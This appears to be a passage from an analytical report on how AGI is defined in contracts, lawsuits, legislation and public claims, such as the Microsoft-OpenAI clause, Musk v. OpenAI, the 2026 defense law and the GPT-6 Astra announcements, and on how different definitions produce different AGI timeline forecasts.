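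By then, less depended on the verdict on AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models ran until 2032 and covered models built after AGI, according to *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*. Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights once AGI was reached, including the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when AGI was verified or after 2030, whichever came first.

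On February 27, 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same. Outsiders could not tell what that definition was, because the companies had not published it and the 2019 contract was not yet public. It could have been the Charter's wording, that wording plus the $100 billion, or something the companies had agreed in October.

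### Dates instead of a definition

Two months later the companies changed their contract so that its terms no longer depended on AGI. Under the amendment of April 27, 2026, OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage stays the same, but the total is capped. Microsoft keeps its license until 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft stops paying a revenue share to OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) said the new terms offered greater predictability. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

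| Version | What it measured | Who decided | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Whether one system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's license would not cover the system |
| 2023, as reported | The same, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI's board | The license would not cover the system |
| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Microsoft would lose exclusivity and access to research methods |
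| February 2026 | Not published, but "unchanged" | OpenAI, then an expert panel | The same as in October |
| April 2026 | Dates and a cap on payments | Nobody has to | Nothing in the published terms |

The reported 2023 license may have given Microsoft more rights than the table suggests. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If so, declaring AGI before 2030 would have had much less effect under the clause than people generally believed.

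The two companies had seven years, good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, and they still ended up with calendar dates, which don't require experts to decide whether they have been reached. This doesn't prove that a usable contract around AGI is impossible, because the companies also wanted to settle other matters, such as OpenAI's freedom to sell through rival cloud services.

### Musk v. OpenAI

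In 2024, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, asked a court for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence", according to Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*. OpenAI's board had never made that determination. Musk's complaint asserted that "GPT-4 is an AGI algorithm" and therefore outside Microsoft's license, The Decoder reported. A later complaint, excerpted in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, added GPT-4o and OpenAI's next generation of models to the claim. It noted that the defendants denied that any of these was AGI. The dispute thus gave OpenAI, whose mission was about AGI, a legal reason to deny having built it.

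One of the complaint's arguments was that GPT-4 reasoned better than the average human. Reasoning is a single ability, but to count as AGI under the 2019 contract, GPT-4 had to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It could have fallen far short of that standard even if it reasoned better than the average person.

Musk also objected to the people who would decide. Most of OpenAI's directors left after the board fired Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days. In his complaint, as published by The Volokh Conspiracy, Musk called the new directors "ill equipped by design" to judge independently whether OpenAI had attained AGI. His concern about independence was reasonable, whatever the directors' expertise, because their decision would affect their own organization's largest partner.

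The trial began on the day OpenAI and Microsoft announced their April amendment. By then, the case centered on whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust by adding a for-profit business, but AGI still came up constantly. Musk testified that the founders had discussed a for-profit arm that would cease to exist once AGI was "figured out" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Under that arrangement, someone would have had to say when AGI had been reached.

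Emails in *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) show that the founders were fighting over control of AGI in September 2017, the year before the Charter defined it. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, told Musk that the structure under discussion could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". According to notes by Musk's aide Shivon Zilis, the two insisted on an agreement that no one person would have such control. Everyone involved seems to have assumed that they would recognize AGI when they had it.

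In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI, according to The Information. On May 18, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit structure, wrote Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict did not settle whether GPT-4 was AGI or how a court could tell. Musk vowed to appeal, PBS reported.

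### A law that names AGI without defining it

The US Congress has come closer than the courts to adopting a definition. On July 31, 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Defense Department. The bill defines AGI as AI systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", and distinguishes them from narrow systems built for specific tasks.

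The definition covers the same tasks as Ngo's, but its standard is lower and less clear. Matching humans is enough, and "human intelligence" could mean that of an average adult or of a leading physicist. The word "potential" also lets a model count as AGI before it matches people on most tasks. Suppose a model matches an average adult on 40 of 100 cognitive tasks, and its developers expect it to reach 60 after three more months of training. It arguably already has the potential to match people on most tasks, so it could count as AGI before it can do so.

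The final law omitted the definition. House and Senate negotiators included a similar committee in their compromise on the annual defense bill, as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported, and the bill became law on December 18. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) uses the term "artificial general intelligence" four times. It defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", but not AGI.

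The committee must write a policy for AI more advanced than any existing system, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also assess other countries' "pursuit or development" of AGI. The lack of a definition matters less here than it would in a contract, because no payment or right depends on whether AGI exists. Military planners can prepare for much stronger AI without deciding whether to call it AGI. Assessing other countries is harder, because the definition affects what analysts should look for. If AGI includes physical work, they should pay close attention to a country's robot factories, but if it includes only cognitive tasks, the country's computer chips matter much more.

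The committee may struggle to do either job. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and only required it to meet once every three months. The department had to set it up by April 1, 2026, but as of June 30 there was no public sign of whether it had.

The same law contains one AI threshold that anyone with the usage records could apply. Another section requires the department to assess its "major" AI systems, defined as those with at least 500 users in the department each year, excluding systems used only for research or testing. Like the chess test, this threshold is easy to check but may measure the wrong thing. Basumallik and colleagues worry that it would miss some of the most powerful systems, which may have only a few users.

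### The Nature essay and its critics

Anyone can announce that AGI has arrived, and several people did in 2026. In February, Chen and colleagues argued in a *Nature* essay that AI had already reached AGI. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a critique by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, says their case rests on how well AI performs on many different tests and counts success on the Turing test as evidence. This puts the essay close to the definitions based on task performance, and its standard for human level doesn't require AI to beat experts or do most paid work.

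The reply defends an older definition of AGI as flexible competence in a wide range of situations, especially new ones. Its three authors accuse recent writers of weakening the term by counting test scores or measuring economic output. The history doesn't fully support them, because the economic idea is at least as old as the term. Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about replacing human minds at work.

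The reply's argument about tests is stronger. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a version of the Turing test by using superficial tricks on non-expert judges. Developers also train models on material that closely resembles the tests. In medical studies the reply cites, models still answered accurately when important information was missing, but became unstable after small changes to the questions. If a model can diagnose a patient without the information a doctor would need, the test probably isn't measuring the ability to diagnose.

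Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and argue that behavior alone can't establish intelligence. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, even among photographs they haven't seen before, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason abstractly. In one experiment, language models and people often gave the same ratings of how reliable news sources were. But when the evidence was limited, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident answers.

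This would be a serious objection to a definition of AGI based on human-like thought, but neither the Charter's definition nor Ngo's depends on how a machine gets its results. The models also behaved differently from the people, since the researchers could see that the models were overconfident. A better test could include more cases with thin evidence and penalize confident mistakes, so the example is a stronger reason to make behavioral tests harder than to abandon them.

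The reply's economic evidence is weaker still. It cites an estimate that AI automation would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, and evidence that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI. Both depend heavily on how quickly firms adopt AI and how well they use it. They count against the claim that AI has transformed the economy, but Chen and colleagues' claim was about what AI can do.

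### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Brockman's claim in September is less clear, because he seemed to use more than one definition. At the briefing on GPT-6 Astra he stressed "computer use", the model's ability to operate software through a screen as a person does. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, he thought this could mark the start of the AGI era. The ability matters for the Charter definition because much office work happens in programs that an AI couldn't otherwise control. But an AI can operate a program without doing the job better than the person who normally uses it.

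In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman gave a different standard, based on whether a system works as you would expect "a real AI" to work, by learning from you and adapting to your needs. This is closer to Chollet's emphasis on learning, but it depends on each user's expectations. When the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning, Brockman replied that it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories in the model itself or in written notes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would presumably disagree, since they care about how a machine produces its behavior.

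Brockman also called AGI "this blurry thing". He said people at OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize as the arrival of AGI, but that it hadn't worked out like that at all. According to a report that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

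If AGI is a spiritual concept, no test could show whether it has been reached. This matters because OpenAI uses the term for more than inspiration. Its legal mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and its Charter still promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first. If only OpenAI's leaders can say what AGI means, outsiders have little chance of holding the company to either commitment.

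Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term, and jokes that using it as one has no downside. But he calls the declaration flippant, and argues that it undercuts OpenAI's real progress and won't help with the growing backlash against AI. Before April, a formal declaration would also have set off the process in the Microsoft agreement. OpenAI may have waited until a claim no longer had that consequence, but the timing could also reflect the strength of Astra, which was much stronger than OpenAI's earlier models. Fried also reported that Brockman presented his view as a personal belief.

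OpenAI may still benefit from the claim. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But shortly before the launch, Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that a declaration would have no significance, although he also thought AGI was "sort of" here or at least close.

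Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had already claimed in March that AGI was here, and a few days after Astra's release he wrote that "AGI has arrived". He gave no definition, so nobody can check whether he is right. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and is a major partner of OpenAI, so Huang had a commercial interest in the claim, though this doesn't make him wrong.

Some critics were no more precise. Walsh said he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He was probably right that such things exist, but they count against Astra being AGI only if AGI must match *all* human cognitive abilities, as Demis Hassabis requires. Under a definition that requires only most of them, a system can fail at a few things that children find easy and still be AGI. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said she didn't believe Astra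 was AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason to call the question undetermined rather than to answer no, because neither answer can be justified without a standard.

Even OpenAI's definition changed as journalists repeated it. Information Age left out the word "highly" before "autonomous". Forlini wrote that OpenAI had once defined AGI as a system that can do *all* economically valuable work as well as humans or better. This is stricter than the Charter, which says "most", but it is also looser because it accepts performance equal to humans, while the Charter requires systems to outperform them. A reader who checked Astra against each article's definition could reach different verdicts without noticing that the definitions differed.

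### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared the model with tests that scientists had proposed over several decades. It notes that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and says that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

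The society therefore used many tests instead of one. Its list includes Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and a test by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made up of ten very different tasks. Marcus and Brundage specified in advance that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality, so nobody can move the pass mark to fit a particular model. Marcus, who also co-wrote the reply in *Nature*, cited these tasks when he responded to Huang.

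The review found evidence that Astra has several abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence, including learning unfamiliar games and using a computer. For other abilities, nobody had tested Astra directly. In some cases, including the imitation game, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. Many of Astra's own scores came from OpenAI, which chose what to test and publish.

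The society also warned against crediting one system with another's work. The proposed Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal OpenAI model, not Astra, so it is evidence for Brockman's belief that OpenAI had reached AGI but not for Huang's claim, which was about Astra's release.

A comparison like this can't settle whether Astra is AGI, because it includes no rule for how many tests a system must pass or which matter most. Readers who care about robots will look at the coffee test, while those who care about jobs will look at Nilsson's. The comparison is still more useful than either announcement, because both groups can see from it which evidence is missing.

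### Who writes, certifies and revises

Aguilera Briones argues that anyone judging a definition of AGI should look at the people behind it as well as its wording. The audit in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* covers who wrote the definition, who has a material interest in the verdict, who certifies that a system meets the definition, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the result, and who may change the rule. The table applies these questions to the Microsoft clause and the claims about Astra.

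| Question | Microsoft clause, 2019 | Microsoft clause, October 2025 | Claims about Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the definition? | OpenAI and Microsoft, from OpenAI's Charter | Not disclosed | Nobody gave one |
| Who has an interest in the verdict? | Both companies | Both companies | OpenAI and Nvidia, among others |
| Who certifies it? | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, then an unnamed panel | Each speaker, or each user |
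| Can outsiders verify or appeal? | No process made public | The panel verifies; no appeal made public | Anyone can test Astra, but against no agreed standard |
| Who may change the rule? | The two companies | The two companies | Anyone |

Aguilera Briones stresses that a definition isn't false just because the people applying it have a stake in the verdict. OpenAI's board might have judged the company's systems honestly, but nobody else could have checked. The five questions also explain why the 2025 panel was only a partial improvement. It made certification more independent but left the definition secret and let the two interested companies control any changes.

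Letting a government decide whether AGI has been reached wouldn't automatically solve the problem. Aguilera Briones warns that a national ministry or a favored domestic company can capture a definition just as a foreign AI company can. A country can reasonably adopt a definition that someone else wrote, provided it can examine the definition, contest changes, certify results for itself and stop using it. Few governments could do these things with a definition that two companies keep private.

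The paper distinguishes who may change a rule from whether the rule stays comparable over time. Suppose a panel defines AGI as passing 80 of 100 tests, then raises the standard to 90 after a model passes 83. This is unfair to the developer even if the panel is completely independent. If the panel announces the new standard in advance and applies it only to later models, everyone can still interpret the old result. ARC Prize does roughly this with its puzzles, releasing harder versions while still reporting scores on the earlier ones. In September 2026, executives declared AGI without a published test, although a group that had published one would not declare it.

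Aguilera Briones acknowledges that one person did all the audit's scoring, so other people still need to apply the method independently and see whether they agree. This affects the scores more than the five questions, because two people could easily disagree about whether a definition's treatment of autonomy is "low" or "partial", but they should agree about who signed a public contract. Answering the questions also doesn't settle which arrangement is best or how much independence is enough.

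Aguilera Briones also assumes that a definition is meant to support a public yes-or-no verdict, and concedes that people with other purposes should weigh the criteria differently. Forecasters may prefer a definition that fits a measurable trend, even if it would make a poor legal standard. Contracts and laws can often avoid the need for a verdict by naming a specific ability or, as Microsoft and OpenAI eventually did, a date.

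The Pentagon committee's report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, and must cover what other countries are doing to develop AGI. Congress removed the definition of AGI from the original bill, so the committee's officials will have to choose a definition and apply it themselves.

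## What each definition implies for timelines

The Pentagon committee's choice of definition will affect how urgent its work looks, because current forecasts for things called AGI range from 2027 to the second half of the century. The forecasts differ partly because people disagree about how fast AI is improving, and partly because they use one name for events that could be many years apart.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

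The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, final version 2025) reports the results.

Some participants predicted when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others predicted when full automation of labor (FAOL) would arrive, meaning when, for every occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people can. Both groups were told to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as eligibility to serve on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

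| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must be able to do | Every task | Every occupation |
| Answers in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10 percent chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50 percent chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50 percent date in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50 percent date in the 2016 survey | 2061 | 2136 |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* put the two questions to different participants, so the gap doesn't mean that individuals contradicted themselves. But it assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views on average. Only 15 percent of the people contacted at working email addresses took part. That could bias both dates, but it doesn't explain why they differ.

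Participants put full automation of labor (FAOL) 69 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the gap was even larger in 2016 and 2022. This is puzzling because HLMI looks like the harder target. If machines can do every task in a nurse's job better and more cheaply, including deciding what to do next, they can do the nurse's job. FAOL also requires only that someone *could* build the machines. It should therefore arrive at about the same time as HLMI, or earlier.

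Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they point to some differences between the questions. Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This probably explains little of the gap, since it would matter only if participants expected disasters that delay automation by decades. The FAOL group also had to predict first when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated.

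That sequence is a more plausible cause. Someone who has just picked the hardest job to automate will probably answer the next question with that job in mind. Someone asked about "every task" may think of ordinary tasks and overlook the hardest ones. Asking some people about FAOL without the earlier questions would test this explanation.

Participants may also have considered adoption despite the instructions. Sarma and colleagues make a similar mistake in their RAND report, describing FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists can misread the question when writing about it, participants could easily have done so during a long survey.

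The exact year 2116 deserves little weight. Grace and colleagues asked each participant for three pairs of years and probabilities, fitted a curve to each set and averaged the curves. Half of the participants gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The 50 percent date for FAOL was 93 years ahead, so for these participants it depends on extending the curve far beyond the years they were asked about. The question format also affected the HLMI forecasts. Participants who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50 percent date 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

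These results suggest that people may give later dates for the Charter definition than for Ngo's, even if they have the same view of AI. Ngo's definition is about tasks, like HLMI, while the Charter's is about work, which is closer to FAOL. The difference in dates could be much smaller here, however, because both definitions require only "most", so forecasters don't have to imagine automating every last occupation.

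The survey's forecasts are now dated. GPT-4 was seven months old when participants answered, and the HLMI date had moved 13 years closer in a single year. Sarma and colleagues also mention a pattern in older predictions, based on limited data, in which forecasters put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked. The survey's 2047 estimate, which was 24 years away at the time, fits that pattern.

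### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of advanced AI into three stages. *Capability* begins when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* begins when the ability is part of widely used products or workflows. *Societal transformation* begins when its effects on productivity, jobs, national security or international politics become large enough to measure.

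AI researchers usually forecast when AI will reach a given level of capability, while economists usually forecast when it will transform the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. They disagree only if the researcher also expects employment to change rapidly, or if the economist doubts that AGI will exist by 2030.

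The time between stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI may spread faster because companies can deliver it over the internet, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a hospital or an insurance company around one, so the number of users is weak evidence of how soon AI will do most of the work there.

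The blogger Scott Alexander gives separate estimates for capability and deployment in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 25 percent chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50 percent chance by 2034 and a 75 percent chance by 2045. He then gives a 25 percent chance that it will take less than three years from that point for AI to actually do half of knowledge-work jobs, and a 50 percent chance that it will take less than ten. For comparison, he thinks personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in them.

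Adding the two middle estimates gives a deployment date of around 2044, though this is approximate because the two delays may be related and medians don't add exactly. If Alexander counted only work that AI actually does, his AGI date would be about ten years later without any change in his view of the technology.

### One forecaster, three AGI dates

The same forecast can give different dates for AGI, depending on the definition. For example, a hypothetical forecaster, Anna, expects AI to beat most experts at desk work in 2028, outperform people at most paid work, including physical work, in 2034, and be doing most of that work in practice by 2040. She would say AGI arrives in 2028 under a definition based on beating most experts, in 2034 under the plain wording of the Charter, and in 2040 if the Charter required deployment.

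Suppose Boris, also invented, expects slower progress at every stage.

| Event | Anna | Boris |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats most experts at desk work | 2028 | 2034 |
| AI can outperform people at most paid work | 2034 | 2042 |
| AI does most of that work in practice | 2040 | 2055 |

If Anna uses the Charter definition and Boris uses the expert one, both predict AGI in 2034. A journalist might report that they agree, although Boris expects every event six to fifteen years later than Anna does. If Anna counts only deployment, her date becomes 2040 and she sounds more skeptical than Boris. Definitions can therefore hide real disagreement or create the appearance of it, and averaging AGI dates from people who use different definitions gives a number with no clear meaning.

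### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses an unusually exact definition of AGI. It reports forecasts collected in April and May 2026 from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction). To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to be able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The human standard was performance in 2025.

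This definition specifies several things that OpenAI and Ngo both left open, including the reference year, the meaning of "most" and the limit on cost. It is closer to Ngo's because it leaves out physical work and compares AI with very good professionals. But it is much stricter, since a system that failed in even one occupation would not qualify.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

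Multiplying the experts' two medians gives about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, rather than 50 percent, because the 2050 date leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. The overall chance would reach 50 percent in about 2057. This conversion is rough, since the two medians may come from different people.

The experts saw an even chance that by 2030 AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take human experts eight hours. They expected this narrower milestone about 20 years before AGI as the institute defined it. Someone who called the software milestone "AGI" could therefore cite these experts for a date they would reject under the institute's definition.

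The panel also expects AI to transform society before it can beat strong professionals in every desk job, as the definition requires. On average, experts gave a 70 percent chance that by 2040 AI's impact would at least equal that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Their answers imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039.

### Metaculus's weak and strong questions

Metaculus, a website where people make and score forecasts, has two well-known questions about AGI. Both require a single system to pass a fixed set of tests, so a collection of specialist programs doesn't count. The tests for the easier question, often called "weak AGI", are a Turing test, puzzles about ambiguous sentences, the mathematics section of the SAT, and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

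A developer can settle Metaculus' question *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* by demonstrating a system that passes its tests or by making a confident, credible statement that a system can pass them. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts vote. Greg Brockman's statement that OpenAI had reached AGI would not have been enough, because he didn't claim that a system could pass these tests.

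The harder question, "strong AGI", requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it as a machine and can send it images and audio as well as text. The system must also control a robot that assembles a model car from instructions, answer difficult questions in many subjects and solve interview-style programming problems. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies these rules for a prediction market.

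In October 2025, the community forecast on *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was for strong AGI to arrive in June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. By March 2026, the forecast was September 2032, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2020 the forecast was about 2070.

Neither Metaculus question is very close to the Charter definition or Ngo's. A system could pass every test and still be worse than most experts at law or medicine. It could also beat experts at all desk work and fail the test because it can't build a model car. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting sites tend to produce early dates because a question with checkable criteria has to be narrower than AGI, and narrower targets are easier to reach. The robot requirement has the opposite effect, making the dates later than they would be for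 cognitive tasks alone.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project forecasts a series of milestones in AI research and beyond. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) comes later, at roughly the point where a company would prefer automated researchers with no human colleagues to a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

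This differs from an earlier definition in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which required a SAR to match the world's top human AI researcher while working faster, at a cost low enough for a company to run many copies. The newer wording could be easier to meet, because a company might prefer a million fairly good automated researchers to a few hundred brilliant people, even if no copy could match the best of those people.

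The last milestone here is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also describes it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. TED-AI is a stricter form of the expert definition than Ngo's, which requires a system to beat only most experts on most tasks.

In the November 2026 update, all the forecasters thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50 percent chance of a SAR before 2029.

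Headlines about superhuman AI in 2027 are often based on the SAR forecast, but a SAR isn't AGI under either main definition, because it only has to be superhuman at AI research. A system that could do nothing else would fail the Charter definition because few people do that job, and would fail Ngo's because AI research is a small part of cognitive work.

### Legg, Hassabis and Erdil

In November 2026, Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to the news site Digg. Minimal AGI only has to perform the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. His DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said in 2026 that he expects AGI within two to three years, which would be 2028 or 2029 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). But his definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities.

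Legg and Hassabis give similar dates for very different targets. This could be because Hassabis expects faster progress than Legg, or because both expect AI to move quickly from ordinary human ability to the rarest achievements, but we can't tell which from the dates alone.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. But he also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

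The table groups the forecasts by the main definition they most resemble.

| Target | Forecast | Closest definition | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED-AI | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 | Expert | Top experts, virtually all tasks |
| The expert panel's AGI | 80 percent before 2100; median of 2050 if it happens | Expert | Every desk occupation, with a cost limit |
| Hassabis's AGI | 2028 or 2029 | Expert | All human cognitive abilities |
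| Alexander's AGI | 50 percent by 2034 | Charter | Knowledge work only, but 90 percent of jobs |
| Erdil's full automation | Median of 2040 | Charter | All work, not most |
| Legg's minimal AGI | 65 percent before 2028 | Neither | Ordinary tasks, typical people |
| SAR | Likely in 2027 | Neither | One occupation |
| Strong AGI on Metaculus | September 2032, as of March 2026 | Neither | Fixed tests, including a robot |

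Harder targets don't generally have later dates, so definitions don't explain most of the spread. TED-AI is one of the hardest targets in the table and has one of the earliest dates. Erdil's full automation sounds harder than the expert panel's AGI, especially if it includes physical work, but his median is ten years earlier.

### Disagreement about the same target

Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI. They note that people with similar training who work in the same organization and have the same data often reach very different conclusions.

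Comparing TED-AI with the expert panel's AGI supports this. Both definitions require beating very strong professionals at nearly all desk work, and TED-AI sets the higher standard. Yet Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's answers imply only about a 20 percent chance for its AGI by 2039. The panel's definition also requires a commercial product, a capped price and agreement by most panelists, but these conditions would not plausibly add more than ten years.

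New evidence may explain part of the gap, because the panel answered six months before Lifland and colleagues published their update. The panel may also have been too cautious. Its experts predicted that the longest 80 percent time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open. That error concerns software tasks, though, and doesn't show that the panel is equally wrong about every desk job.

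Even people who use the same term and have seen the same evidence disagree. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the November update and puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, while the update's forecasters think it is more likely than not. We can tell that this difference is fairly small because they share a definition.

Much larger differences can also remain when forecasters share a definition. In an earlier forecast, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" precise enough to test, then gave it about a 6 percent chance. The author objected to the expected speed of progress, not the definition.

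The Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics of which six were still open in 2025, gave forecasters a much clearer target than AGI. In a 2025 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve one by 2040 at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, arrived in November 2026, about 14 years before the deadline. A mathematician guided the work, so people can still argue about whether AI solved it alone, but the more skeptical quarter underestimated the pace.

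### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

For the shortest forecasts, the main disagreement is about whether AI will speed up its own development. The biggest influence on the November update was a METR report on progress at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving AI about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive earlier model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by then.

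They used several methods to turn this evidence into a date for a SAR, and the results differed by more than a year. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", which includes choosing good experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Restricting the group's full model to futures that match the 1.7 figure gave a median of February 2027.

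Outsiders can't fully check the evidence behind these dates. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data, saying it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). A skeptic of an intelligence explosion said the report "is missing too much". METR's Ajeya Cotra, who is very worried about such an explosion, agreed that people need much more and much better evidence. METR also measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, and those scores may improve faster than AI's performance at less tidy work.

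This disagreement also affects how much definitions matter. If AI research doubled the speed of everything Anna predicted after 2028, her AGI date would stay at 2028 for expert-level desk work, but move from 2034 to 2031 for most paid work and from 2040 to 2034 for wide adoption. With a much greater acceleration, all three dates could fall within a year or two, and the choice of definition would hardly change the forecast.

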